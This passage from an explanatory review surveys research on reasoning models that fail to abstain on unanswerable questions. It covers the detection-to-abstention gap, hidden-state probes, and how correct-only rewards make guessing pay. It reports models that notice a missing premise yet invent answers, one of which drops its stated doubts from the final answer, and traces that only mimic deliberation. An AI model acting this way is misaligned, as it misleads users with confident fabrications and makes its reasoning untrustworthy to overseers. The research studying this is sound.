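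The cap also affected the other pair. On some datasets, DeepSeek's model continued its reasoning trace in the space reserved for the answer, despite the signal to stop thinking. The judge would then have read some of that trace, and traces contain more expressions of doubt than final answers do. If this affected the score, it probably made the DeepSeek model look better at abstaining than it was.

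### Six more pairs in 2026

Two pairs from early 2025 are weak evidence for a general claim. In September 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues added six more, comparing the reasoning and instruct versions of Qwen3 at two sizes (4 and 32 billion parameters), Olmo 3.1 32B, Falcon-H1 7B, Phi-4-mini, and Llama 3.1 8B, whose reasoning version is another DeepSeek distillation. They gave each model 1,000 questions, half from *AbstentionBench* and half in the style of GSM8K.

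The researchers compared the share of answerable questions each model got right with the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained. The reasoning models did better at answering than at abstaining, while the instruct models did the reverse, a result that came mainly from four of the six pairs. Across all six pairs, the gap between answering and abstaining was 1.67 larger in the reasoning models (interval 1.54 to 1.80).

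That number is in log-odds, the usual scale for this kind of statistical model, so it needs translating. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and a difference of 1.67 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 5.3. Suppose an instruct model answers 70 per cent of the answerable questions correctly and abstains on 70 per cent of the unanswerable ones. If its reasoning version also answers 70 per cent correctly, a shift of 1.67 puts its abstention rate at about 30 per cent. If the reasoning version is better at answering, and gets 80 per cent right, its abstention rate would be about 43 per cent. (Both examples are arithmetic on the published coefficient, read in the ordinary way, and don't describe a particular model.)

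The gap is large, but part of it comes from reasoning models' better answers rather than from a difference in abstention rates. It also doesn't show whether a model has good judgement or is just cautious. A model that abstained on everything would score 100 per cent on the unanswerable questions and zero on the rest, and would look like an extreme case of the instruct pattern. Tsvilodub and colleagues warned every model that information might be missing, which may have led some of the instruct models to decline questions they could have answered.

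The same warning makes the result harder to dismiss for the reasoning models. They were explicitly allowed to abstain and told to do so at once, but they were still less reliable at abstaining than at answering. All seven reasoning models in the wider group also abstained less reliably than the people in the researchers' experiment.

Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training causes the gap. Six model pairs that mostly agree make this more plausible than two did. Their design still can't fully isolate the effect of that training, because a developer may train the reasoning and instruct versions separately from a common base, with different data for each. The s1.1 pair is less affected by this problem because one model was trained directly from the other.

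### The exception of o1

The strongest evidence against a simple rule that non-reasoning models abstain more readily comes from the experiment that suggested it. On the defective GSM8K problems, o1, a reasoning model, had the highest abstention rate, at 55.7 per cent. The best non-reasoning model, Gemini 1.5, reached 54.5 per cent. The difference is about seven questions in 582, so the two can fairly be considered tied. But o1 was far ahead of GPT-4o, OpenAI's non-reasoning model, which abstained on 46.9 per cent.

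On the harder MATH set, o1 abstained on 16 of 52 questions and the smaller o1-mini on 13. Four of the five non-reasoning models abstained less often than either, including Phi-3-medium with 12 and GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with 8 each. The exception, Gemma-2-27B, abstained on 20, but it also abstained on 6 of the 52 original, well-posed questions, so some of its success seems to come from a tendency to decline hard problems. The set is too small for firm conclusions, but it doesn't support the idea that non-reasoning models are better at noticing subtle gaps.

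o1 also did well on the two easy sets, with 78 per cent on the formulas and 99 per cent on the shuffled stories. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 6 per cent of the formulas, and QwQ on none. Whatever separates o1 from these models, both groups consist of reasoning models.

o1 does worse in the results from Kirichenko and colleagues, but its shortfall is still far smaller than the drops in the matched pairs. It abstained on 66 per cent of the unanswerable questions, 3 points below GPT-4o, and did better than GPT-4o on two of the sets with false premises. OpenAI has not published a non-reasoning model from which it built o1, so there is no matched pair to test. The results would be consistent with o1 losing some of its willingness to abstain during reasoning training and OpenAI restoring it afterwards, or with the training including unanswerable questions from the start.

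OpenAI's later o3-mini did much worse than o1 on two of the four sets, scoring 23.7 per cent on GSM8K and 11.5 per cent on MATH. So a model's developer is no better a guide to its performance than the type of model.

o1 often abstained correctly on defective problems, but it wrote 2.4 times as many tokens on them as on sound ones in GSM8K, and 1.7 times as many in MATH.

### When a prompt to reason helps

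A different kind of evidence comes from robotics. In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (January 2026) tested vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on judging how far a task has progressed. A model receives a demonstration of a complete task, such as a robot stacking blocks, as a series of pictures or a list of written steps. It then receives one picture from partway through and estimates the progress as a percentage. The benchmark has 3,325 such pictures from 240 recorded tasks.

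Some of the cases have no answer, and the correct response is "N/A". The written steps may describe stacking bowls while the picture shows a stack of cups, or the robot may be holding a white block that isn't in the demonstration. Zhang and colleagues made these mismatches by replacing the object in the instructions or by editing the picture, and people rejected about three-quarters of the edited pictures as unconvincing.

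In one setup, the models gave their estimates directly. In the other, the prompt made them first choose the step that best matched the picture and explain the choice, then compare the picture with that step and give a score. Most models recognised more of the unanswerable cases when they had to reason first. The improvement was greatest with written demonstrations, where models that answered directly usually gave a percentage even though no step matched the picture.

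The matched pairs showed the opposite, but "reasoning" means something different here. Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt and left the models' training alone. Their prompt also made the model check answerability first, because it had to look for a matching step before estimating anything and write "n/a" if it found none. A mathematics problem doesn't require this check, so a model can go straight to a solution and try to work around the missing number.

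With written demonstrations in the prompt, several models also began to reject answerable cases. The rate of these false rejections rose from zero to 29.4 per cent in the largest Qwen2.5-VL model and to 20.1 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter version, so some of their improvement on unanswerable cases must come from a general reluctance to answer. False rejections fell from 43.1 to 14.6 per cent in the largest InternVL3.5 model and barely changed in GPT-5, from 7.0 to 7.4 per cent.

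So the experiment doesn't refute the results from the matched pairs, which concern training, but it does rule out the broader claim that writing out intermediate steps makes a model worse at recognising unanswerable questions. Zhang and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write out such steps, with unanswerable questions among its training examples, and it ranked at or near the top in recognising them.

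### Long traces and invented answers are separate failures

Long traces and failure to abstain are separate problems, though they occur together on some questions. On the defective GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about twice as much as o3-mini, which wrote about twice as much as o1-mini. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 16.5 per cent of the problems, o3-mini on 23.7 per cent and o1-mini on 40.0 per cent. Some of this link is almost automatic, because a model can stop writing once it decides to abstain.

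The link does not hold elsewhere, however. On the formulas, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen wrote 45 times as much as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and abstained on one fewer of the 50 questions. On the MATH set, s1.1 wrote nearly 18 times as much as the same instruct model, and both abstained on 8 questions. o1 wrote longer traces and abstained often, while GPT-4o wrote little on the defective GSM8K problems and failed to abstain more than half the time.

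The two failures also harm different people. A long trace costs whoever pays for the computing, while an invented answer misleads the user, who may never see the trace. Fixing one may not fix the other. If a developer halved the length of s1.1's traces on the GSM8K problems without changing its conclusions, the model would be much cheaper to run but would still answer about five out of six questions that have no answer.

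## Do reasoning models notice that something is missing?

Reasoning models often notice early that something is missing. In April 2025 Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o check the traces of four open reasoning models on grade-school problems with a missing number. In between 83 and 100 per cent of the traces, the model expressed suspicion that the problem was incomplete, on average within the first four paragraphs, but it rarely declined to answer. In a stricter measurement from May 2026, models noticed the flaw only about half the time, so researchers still disagree about how much of the failure comes from not noticing the flaw and how much from noticing it and continuing anyway.

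### Suspicion in the first few paragraphs

Fan and colleagues split each response at its blank lines and gave GPT-4o one paragraph at a time. They asked whether the paragraph expressed doubt that the problem included all the information needed to answer it, and stopped at the first yes. For the 582 defective GSM8K problems, the table gives the share of responses with at least one such paragraph, the average position of the first one, and the average length of a response in paragraphs.

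| Model | Responses that voice suspicion | First suspicion (paragraph) | Length (paragraphs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 100% | 1.6 | 79.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.6% | 1.8 | 97.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 2.0 | 54.2 |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 83.3% | 3.9 | 54.9 |

On average, s1.1's reasoning mentioned the problem in the first or second paragraph and then continued for about 78 more. Yet s1.1, DeepSeek-R1 and the distilled Qwen model each abstained on at most a quarter of these questions. The gap between noticing the problem and abstaining was even wider on the formulas with undefined letters, where every trace from all four models contained some suspicion about the question, but QwQ still answered all 50.

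The bar for "suspicion" was low. In its trace on the price of Kyle's book, DeepSeek-R1 noted in the first paragraph that the question doesn't mention a discount, which would probably count. It called the price impossible to determine only in the fourth paragraph, then wrote more than 24 further paragraphs.

Fan and colleagues also describe the judge as "not very stable" and ran it three times to compensate. It read each paragraph without the question, and they report its results only for defective problems, so readers can't tell how often it would find doubt in traces about sound problems. Random errors alone are unlikely to explain the average first detection at paragraph 1.6, though, because the judge would have to wrongly flag about six paragraphs in ten.

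Tsvilodub and colleagues (September 2026) found that models need at most about a quarter of the trace to identify what is missing. The table implies a smaller share, 2 to 7 per cent, but a model can have a passing doubt well before it works out what is missing. On either figure, most of the trace comes after the model has noticed a problem.

### Noticing and acting as separate measures

Gu and colleagues gave the mismatch a name, the detection-to-abstention gap, and three measures to describe it. (They went on to train models to close it.) The first two are the detection rate and the abstention rate, which they call the overall abstention rate. The third, abstention at detection, covers only the questions on which the model noticed the flaw:

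abstention at detection = (noticed and abstained) / (noticed).

In their main results, Gu and colleagues divide a model's overall abstention rate by its detection rate to calculate how often it abstains once it notices the flaw. This is valid only if the model never abstains without noticing the flaw. To check, five people read 200 abstaining responses and found that all 200 identified the missing condition.

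DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had a detection rate of 45.3 per cent and an overall abstention rate of 18.6 per cent, so about 41 per cent of detections led to abstention (18.6 / 45.3). Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had rates of 52.9 and 21.1 per cent, so about 40 per cent of its detections did. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 unanswerable questions.

| Outcome per 1,000 unanswerable questions | DeepSeek distillation (14B) | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
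|---|---|---|
| Noticed the flaw and abstained | 186 | 211 |
| Noticed the flaw and answered anyway | 267 | 318 |
| Did not notice the flaw | 547 | 471 |

The bottom row accounts for more of the failures than the middle row, which Gu and colleagues stress. The DeepSeek model failed on 814 of the 1,000 questions, and in two-thirds of those failures it never noticed the flaw. The Qwen model never noticed it in 60 per cent of its failures. If these figures are right, both models would still invent answers to about half of the unanswerable questions even if they acted on every doubt they voiced.

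### Why the two studies disagree

The same division gives much lower rates of abstention after detection for the 2025 data: about 16 per cent for s1.1, 17 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 30 per cent for the distilled Qwen model. These models noticed the flaw far more often than the ones Gu and colleagues tested, but were less likely to act on it once they had.

Yet the two studies report similar abstention rates, 16 to 25 per cent in one and 19 to 21 per cent in the other. They disagree on how to divide the failures between not noticing and noticing without abstaining, and that division depends heavily on what counts as noticing. A lenient judge raises the detection rate and lowers abstention at detection by the same factor, because the detection rate is the denominator.

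Fan and colleagues' judge was more lenient than Gu and colleagues'. It counted a model as noticing the problem if a single paragraph expressed doubt, even if the next paragraph dismissed it. Gu and colleagues gave their judge the question and the whole response, and asked once whether the model had detected the missing conditions, so a brief doubt among fifty paragraphs of calculation could easily go uncounted. In a check on 300 responses, their judge agreed with five human annotators 95.67 per cent of the time.

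One rule in that human check may have made the measured detection rate too low. The annotators marked a response as negative if it assumed unstated conditions or invented a missing premise, but Gu and colleagues don't make clear whether this rule applied to detection as well as abstention. If it did, some responses that noticed the missing information and then filled it in would have been counted as not noticing. The difference between detection and abstention is meant to capture these responses.

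The questions also differ. A grade-school problem is short, so a missing number is fairly easy to spot. Gu and colleagues' broader mix includes the MediQ medical questions, on which models tested in the original benchmark almost never abstained. A model may not notice that a multiple-choice question leaves out details about the patient, because the answer options make it look like an ordinary exam question.

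Familiar wording can have the same effect in mathematics. Gu and colleagues examined a multiple-choice question about the probability that three points all lie within one radius of each other. The question omits how the points are chosen and which kind of distance it means. An untreated model assumed the standard contest version and immediately began calculating chords. The entropy of each token, which is near zero when the model gives almost all the probability to one continuation, stayed low through most of the assumptions, so the model was not hesitating over them. This is only one example, but encouraging a model to act on its doubts would not help with a response like this.

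On short problems with a missing number, the evidence suggests that models suspect early on that something is missing but do not act on it. On a broader mix of problems, a large share of the errors probably occur because models do not notice. Running both judges on the same traces would show how large that share is, but neither team did this.

### What fills the rest of the trace

Fan and colleagues picked out five recurring moves in a long s1.1 trace. The model rereads the question, recalls background knowledge, proposes an assumption, doubts its own reasoning, and pauses to check earlier steps. An invented example for the problem about James's sprints shows how they combine:

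> James runs 3 sprints, 3 times a week, so that is 9 sprints. But the length of a sprint isn't given. Let me read the question again. It asks for total metres, so there must be a number. Maybe a standard sprint is 100 metres? Then the total is 900. Wait, it could also be 60. Perhaps the user left out part of the problem. Alternatively, they may want a formula. But the question says "how many", so let me go back to 100.

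The model cannot find the length of a sprint by rereading the question, so it can end this loop only by abstaining or settling on a guess.

In one trace, s1.1 was asked for the value of ((γ)) + Ξ, with neither symbol defined. It wrote in its third paragraph that it had no additional information. It then counted the letters in "gamma", looked up the position of Ξ in the Greek alphabet and considered 5 + 14 = 19. Dozens of paragraphs later, it had ruled out readings based on the programming language APL and surface tension in chemistry, and had narrowed the options to 17 and 63. It chose 63 because γ and Ξ stand for 3 and 60 in Greek numerals. The final answer presented this as a straightforward sum and left out the doubts expressed in the trace.

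Word counts show the same pattern across the GSM8K problems. Each cell below gives the average number of times a word appeared in a response, first for problems with a missing premise and then for the complete originals.

| Model | "wait" | "alternatively" | "perhaps", "maybe", "might" and similar | "check" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.4 / 3.5 | 16.9 / 1.7 | 44.7 / 4.3 | 3.8 / 2.5 |
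| Distilled Qwen | 19.7 / 0.4 | 11.5 / 0.1 | 38.4 / 0.4 | 1.0 / 0.2 |
| s1.1-32B | 21.9 / 6.0 | 42.0 / 4.0 | 84.8 / 7.8 | 5.5 / 3.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 19.4 / 6.4 | 47.0 / 6.7 | 94.1 / 12.4 | 5.0 / 3.4 |

Longer responses contain more of every word, so counts per thousand tokens give a fairer comparison than raw counts, which exaggerate the change. In DeepSeek-R1's responses, the words of conjecture in the fourth column rose from 3.5 to 13.8 per thousand tokens and "alternatively" rose from 1.4 to 5.2. "Wait" rose only from 2.9 to 4.4, and "check" fell from 2.0 to 1.2. QwQ's responses changed in the same directions. So a missing premise changes the style of reasoning as well as its length. For their length, the responses contain several times as much speculation and less checking, perhaps because there is little to check a guess against.

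Fan and colleagues also tried to measure repetition directly. They used a small language model to turn each paragraph of s1.1's responses into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated the similarity of each pair of paragraphs, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.45 for sound problems and 0.50 for defective ones. They interpret the higher average and much lower variance for defective problems as evidence that the model keeps revisiting the same content.

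This is weak evidence, because the difference is small and comes from one model. The comparison also covers only the first 50 paragraphs of responses longer than 50 paragraphs. Responses from s1.1 to defective problems average about 80 paragraphs, so many qualify, but its responses to sound problems average 29, so the sound group must consist of unusually long responses. That group is probably also much smaller, which could account for some of the difference in variance, since averages over fewer responses vary more. The word counts and the traces themselves are better evidence of repetition than these scores.

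Some reasoning traces never reach an answer. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) sorted responses into correct abstentions, invented answers and "cognitive fixation", their term for cases in which the model was still reasoning when it reached a limit of 10,000 tokens. They tested five small reasoning models in August 2025 on SUM, a set of competition-style problems that other researchers had made unanswerable through changes such as deleting or blurring key information and adding unrealistic conditions. The table shows the results for 284 such problems.

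| Model | Correct abstention | Invented answer | No answer within 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distillation, Llama 8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek distillation, Qwen 7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| DeepSeek distillation, Qwen 14B | 36.9% | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% |

All five models failed more often by running out of tokens than by inventing an answer, even though the prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable and not to add assumptions. On UMWP, a set of simpler word problems, invented answers became the main failure. The two smallest models ran out of tokens on about 16 per cent of the unanswerable questions, and the others on 1.3 per cent or less.

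### Stopping a model partway through

A model might write phrases like "the problem doesn't say" out of habit, even if the flaw in the question has no effect on its computation. It might also detect the flaw without mentioning it. Liu and colleagues tested these possibilities in two ways.

The first was to interrupt the trace and make the model answer immediately. They interrupted endless traces at each "wait", and traces that led to invented answers at each paragraph break. In more than half of the endless traces, the model could answer "I don't know" at one of these points. It could also do so in some of the traces that led to invented answers, and larger models could do so more often.

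Because "I don't know" is short enough for a model to produce by chance, the researchers also asked at each stop why the question was unanswerable. A high share of the replies matched explanations that GPT-4o had written in advance. But this second prompt reveals that the question is unanswerable, and a flaw is much easier to find when you know it exists than when you have to suspect it first.

The first prompt has a different weakness. Stopping a trace twenty times gives the model twenty chances to abstain, and on an answerable question some of those abstentions would be wrong. When Liu and colleagues intervened every time a model gave "I don't know" partway through, accuracy on answerable problems fell by up to 6 points. The interruptions show that the model could abstain, but not that it had concluded the question was unanswerable.

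### Reading the internal state

The second test used the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token and uses to predict the next one. Liu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to estimate whether the question is unanswerable. They trained it on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable SUM problems, using 1,000 randomly chosen tokens from each trace.

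The probe became more accurate as the trace went on, and by the end it was right more than 80 per cent of the time for most models. The AUC, a standard measure for such classifiers, is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen unanswerable question higher than a randomly chosen answerable one, so guessing gives 0.5. With complete traces, the AUC on SUM was between 0.88 and 0.94, depending on the model. On UMWP, which the researchers didn't use for training, it was between 0.87 and 0.97, so the probe had learned more than features specific to one dataset.

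Liu and colleagues conclude that the models "err knowingly". They also found a sign of why the knowledge might go unused. When a model reached the point where the probe flagged a SUM question and the researchers asked for an answer on the spot, it gave "I don't know" only 25 to 58 per cent of the time. In the failed traces, "I don't know" also came up less often at the stopping points, and the model gave it a lower probability when it did. (They later used the probe to trigger an intervention during reasoning.)

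However, the probe can't distinguish a model's internal recognition that something is missing from doubts it has already written down, because it reads the hidden states while the model is writing about the problem. If the trace already contains "the length isn't given", the hidden states will reflect those words. A probe that only detected doubtful language would also become more accurate as the trace went on.

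In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) avoid this difficulty by reading the hidden state before the model writes anything. In August 2026 they tested 11 instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on pairs of answerable and impossible prompts. The impossible prompts break a formal rule, for example with a division by zero or a Python expression that raises an error.

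They looked for a single direction in the hidden states that separates impossible prompts from answerable ones. They first removed the 100 main patterns along which the answerable prompts differ, such as topic and wording. Then they subtracted the average hidden state for answerable prompts from the average for impossible ones. A new prompt gets a high score if its hidden state points in the resulting direction. The average AUC was 0.939 and the lowest was 0.841, so the hidden states distinguish the two kinds of prompt before the model generates its first token.

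Du and Hu then asked why the models answer anyway. Instruction-tuned models have another known direction, which controls refusals of harmful requests. It was almost perpendicular to the recognition direction, with an average cosine of 0.087, where 1 would mean that the two coincide and 0 that they are unrelated. A third direction, which separates impossible prompts that a model handled properly from those it answered anyway, overlapped more with the recognition direction, with a cosine of 0.40. Du and Hu describe the failure to abstain as a routing failure, in which the signal exists but the mechanism that makes models refuse harmful requests doesn't use it. They acknowledge that safety refusal is only one possible route to abstention.

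To test whether the direction affects behaviour, the researchers added it to the hidden states while the model wrote, or subtracted it. In Mistral-7B, adding it led the model to treat valid problems as invalid, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Both effects were 33 to 44 percentage points larger than with a random direction of the same size. The other three models were less consistent, and Qwen3-14B did not respond reliably to either change on mathematics. For most of these tests, language models did most of the labelling and one researcher reviewed uncertain cases.

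The gap between recognizing a flawed question and refusing to answer it appears to predate instruction tuning. Six base models already separated impossible mathematics prompts from solvable ones with an AUC of about 0.98, and their recognition and refusal directions were far apart. So reasoning training can't fully explain why models detect a flaw and answer anyway, though it may well widen the gap.

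These results carry over only partly to missing premises. Division by zero is visible in the prompt, but a model can discover that a sprint length is missing only by working out what the answer requires. Du and Hu's nearest equivalent was a set of questions about passages that don't contain the answer. Adding the direction increased abstention on these questions by only 4 to 24 points, and the models abstained too rarely to begin with for the reverse test to be measurable. They found some transfer to the shortened GSM8K problems from *AbstentionBench*, with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.98, but only for detection. They did not test models in reasoning mode.

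Liu and colleagues used the right kind of model and question but can't rule out that the written trace influenced their results. Du and Hu ruled out that influence, but they used a different kind of question and didn't study long traces. Probing a reasoning model's hidden state on Fan and colleagues' matched pairs before the trace begins would combine the strengths of both studies.

### Has the model already decided?

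A model that keeps reasoning may not be undecided. *Reasoning Theater* (March 2026) examines traces that continue after the model's answer is settled, so the later text looks like deliberation but no longer affects the result. If this happened on defective questions, the dozens of paragraphs after the model first suspects a problem would not affect its answer, and it might have settled early on inventing a number.

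This fits some invented answers better than others. The geometry response looks settled from the start, since it committed to the contest version at once. But s1.1 was still choosing between 17 and 63 near the end of its trace. Some of the traces from Liu and colleagues also look undecided, because they never reached an answer and the researchers could obtain "I don't know" at some points in them.

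Liu and colleagues' stopping points could give more direct evidence on this question, because they record what the model would answer at each stage. However, the paper reports only how often "I don't know" appeared and how much probability it received, not when the model's answer last changed, which would be more useful. If the answer stops changing early, a developer can cut the rest of the trace without affecting the answer the user gets. Cutting off a model that is still undecided could produce a guess when the model would later have abstained.

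## Does rewarding only correct answers cause the behaviour?

Rewarding only correct answers teaches models to guess instead of abstaining. In a May 2025 experiment, four models declined fewer unanswerable questions after such training, and in some cases the number fell by more than 80 per cent. There is weaker evidence that the same reward makes models think longer about these questions. The reward can't fully explain either behaviour, because models lose some of their tendency to abstain at an earlier stage of training.

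### Why guessing pays

Suppose a training program gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If the model has a probability *p* of getting a question right, an attempt earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

If only correct answers earn points, "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. A model with a 5 per cent chance on each of 1,000 hard questions scores about 50 points by guessing every time and 0 by always answering "I don't know". Guessing also gives the user about 950 wrong answers instead of none.

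If abstaining earns *c* points, it beats guessing only when *p* is below *c*. With *c* at 0.1, the same model would earn 100 points by abstaining on every question, twice what it would earn by guessing. A penalty for wrong answers also creates a threshold. In Olivia's contest, where a right answer earned 5 points and a wrong one lost 2, a guess earns 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

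*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for answering "I don't know" and found that the size of the reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and invented answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the same reasoning to the tests that developers use to compare models. They compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives no credit for blank answers. In their example, Model A admits when it is unsure and never invents anything. Model B is identical except that it always guesses, and it gets a higher score. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three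 attempts. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a test that scores only correct answers still rewards guessing more than not answering. This is an argument about incentives rather than an experimental result.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that models start inventing answers before any such scoring. They prove that a base model, which learns to imitate the statistics of its training text, will make errors under broad conditions even if the text contains none. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, for example, they expect a base model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

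### Why suspicion never pays

The guessing argument does not by itself explain why models invent answers when a premise is missing. No answer to the problem about James's sprints is correct, so *p* is 0, and a guess earns no more than an abstention. It explains the invented answers only if a habit learned on answerable questions carries over to unanswerable ones.

Another reason to think that rewarding only correct answers might cause the behaviour is that nearly every training question has an answer, because developers choose problems whose answers a program can check. A model that suspects a fact is missing has therefore probably misread the question or overlooked a convention. It earns nothing if it acts on the suspicion, but sometimes earns a point if it rereads the question and carries on.

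To put this in numbers, let *u* be the chance that a question really has no answer when the model suspects that it doesn't. Suppose training gives 1 point for abstaining on an unanswerable question and 0 for abstaining on an answerable one. Abstaining then earns *u* on average. Carrying on earns (1 − *u*) × *p*, because an answer can be right only if the question has one. Abstaining is better when

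u > (1 − u) × p.

If the training set has no unanswerable questions, *u* is 0 and the condition can never hold.

Suppose, using invented rates, that the model suspects a gap in 95 per cent of unanswerable questions and 5 per cent of answerable ones, and that it is right 60 per cent of the time when it carries on with an answerable question. If 10 per cent of the training questions are unanswerable, every 1,000 questions produce 95 correct suspicions and 45 false alarms. So *u* is 95/140, or 68 per cent, and the average reward is 0.68 for abstaining and 0.19 for carrying on. If only 1 per cent are unanswerable, there are about 10 correct suspicions and 50 false alarms. The average reward is then 0.16 for abstaining and 0.50 for carrying on, so training still favours carrying on.

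The arithmetic is certain given the assumptions, but evidence is needed to show whether this kind of training changes what models do with unanswerable questions.

### Training four models with and without unanswerable questions

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran the most direct test in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used reinforcement learning to train two base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two instruct models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They measured how often each model declined unanswerable questions before and after training.

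Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but the refusal rate still fell in all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions. On UMWP, the set of mathematics word problems also in *AbstentionBench*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30 per cent to 8 per cent.

In a second version of the training, Shi and colleagues replaced some of the problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. These came from SUM, a set of problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had rewritten to make them unanswerable. Liu and colleagues later used SUM to test whether models recognise unanswerable questions.

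In each cell of the table, the first number is the result of standard training and the second is the result when 10 per cent of the training problems were unanswerable. SelfAware is a set of factual questions with no answer, such as where all the aliens are located. AMC23 is a set of 40 competition problems that have answers.

| Model | Declined, UMWP | Declined, SelfAware | Declined, SUM | Correct, GSM8K | Correct, AMC23 |
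|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

In three of the four models, the mixed training reversed the fall in refusals and raised them well above their original level. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85 per cent of the UMWP questions, compared with 30 per cent before any reinforcement learning.

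Accuracy usually fell by 5 points or less. The drops were largest on AMC23, reaching 10 points, or four of its 40 problems. The researchers averaged eight runs on this set because it is so small. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, didn't change for the three Qwen models and fell by 3 points for Llama.

The exception is the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which lost 10 points on AMC23 and barely learned to decline. When the share of unanswerable training problems was raised to 30 per cent, it declined about 90 per cent of the time on average, and its accuracy held up. With a 1 per cent share, the models hardly changed, which is consistent with the invented example above. A 50 per cent share cut average accuracy from about 55 to 45 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 36 to 25 per cent in Llama.

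The experiment is good evidence about cause because it compares each model before and after training, with nothing else changed. Training with outcome rewards cut the rate at which models declined unanswerable questions by more than 80 per cent, but that rate was already low. Before training, the models declined at most about 20 per cent of these questions on average.

Shi and colleagues also counted a response as declining only if its final answer was exactly "I don't know". A model that wrote "the length of a sprint is missing" would not have counted, so part of the drop could be a change in wording.

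The gains on SelfAware need similar caution. Shi and colleagues interpret them as a sign that models trained on mathematics learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge in general, but all five of their answerable test sets consist of mathematics or science problems. A model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to anything that didn't look like mathematics would have scored just as well. Ruling this out would also require testing the models on factual questions with known answers.

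Some of the training examples were also flawed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had rewritten and found that about 13 per cent did not meet the standard for a good unanswerable question. When such a problem still had an answer, training rewarded the model for declining to answer, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

### Which stage of training lowers abstention?

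Shi and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to two base models and two instruct models. Developers usually apply it as the last of several training stages. Most release only the final model, but the developers of the Tülu 3 series published a checkpoint from each stage. Kirichenko and colleagues ran *AbstentionBench* on these checkpoints and on the Llama 3.1 base model they were trained from.

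Tülu 3 is trained from a base model in three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example responses, training on preferences between pairs of responses, and reinforcement learning with an outcome reward for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

In most of the benchmark's scenarios, abstention improved over the first two stages, then fell in the third, the only one that uses an outcome reward. The 70-billion-parameter versions followed the same pattern as the 8-billion ones. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that optimising for such a clear-cut reward makes models worse at handling uncertain questions, and this result led them to test reasoning models.

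But in the underspecified-context scenario, the one most like the missing-premise problems, abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning. That stage involves no reward, so the drop must have another cause. Kirichenko and colleagues think the training examples may have included too few prompts of this kind. A model that sees only answered questions could learn from imitation alone to answer every question.

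The Tülu 3 results partly support the claim about guessing. An outcome reward lowers abstention, but for questions with a missing fact, the decline starts earlier in training. The results also come from one family of models, which received relatively little of the long-trace training that produces a reasoning model.

### Why longer thinking might pay

If the reward depends only on the final answer, training favours longer traces whenever they make a correct answer more likely. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a model has an 80 per cent chance of solving a problem after 1,000 tokens and an 81 per cent chance after another 4,000. The extra tokens earn 0.01 points on average, so training favours them. If each token reduced the reward by 0.0001 points, the extra tokens would reduce it by 0.4 points, and the model would do better to stop after the first 1,000.

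The standard way to penalise delay in reinforcement learning is a discount factor, which reduces a reward more the later it arrives. But Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues note in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that developers of language models commonly set this factor to 1, which removes the penalty.

This argument shows that nothing discourages long traces, but not that training will make them longer, since extra tokens that leave *p* unchanged are neither rewarded nor penalised. For a missing-premise question, *p* stays at 0 however long the model thinks, so one again has to assume that a habit of long thinking carries over from answerable questions.

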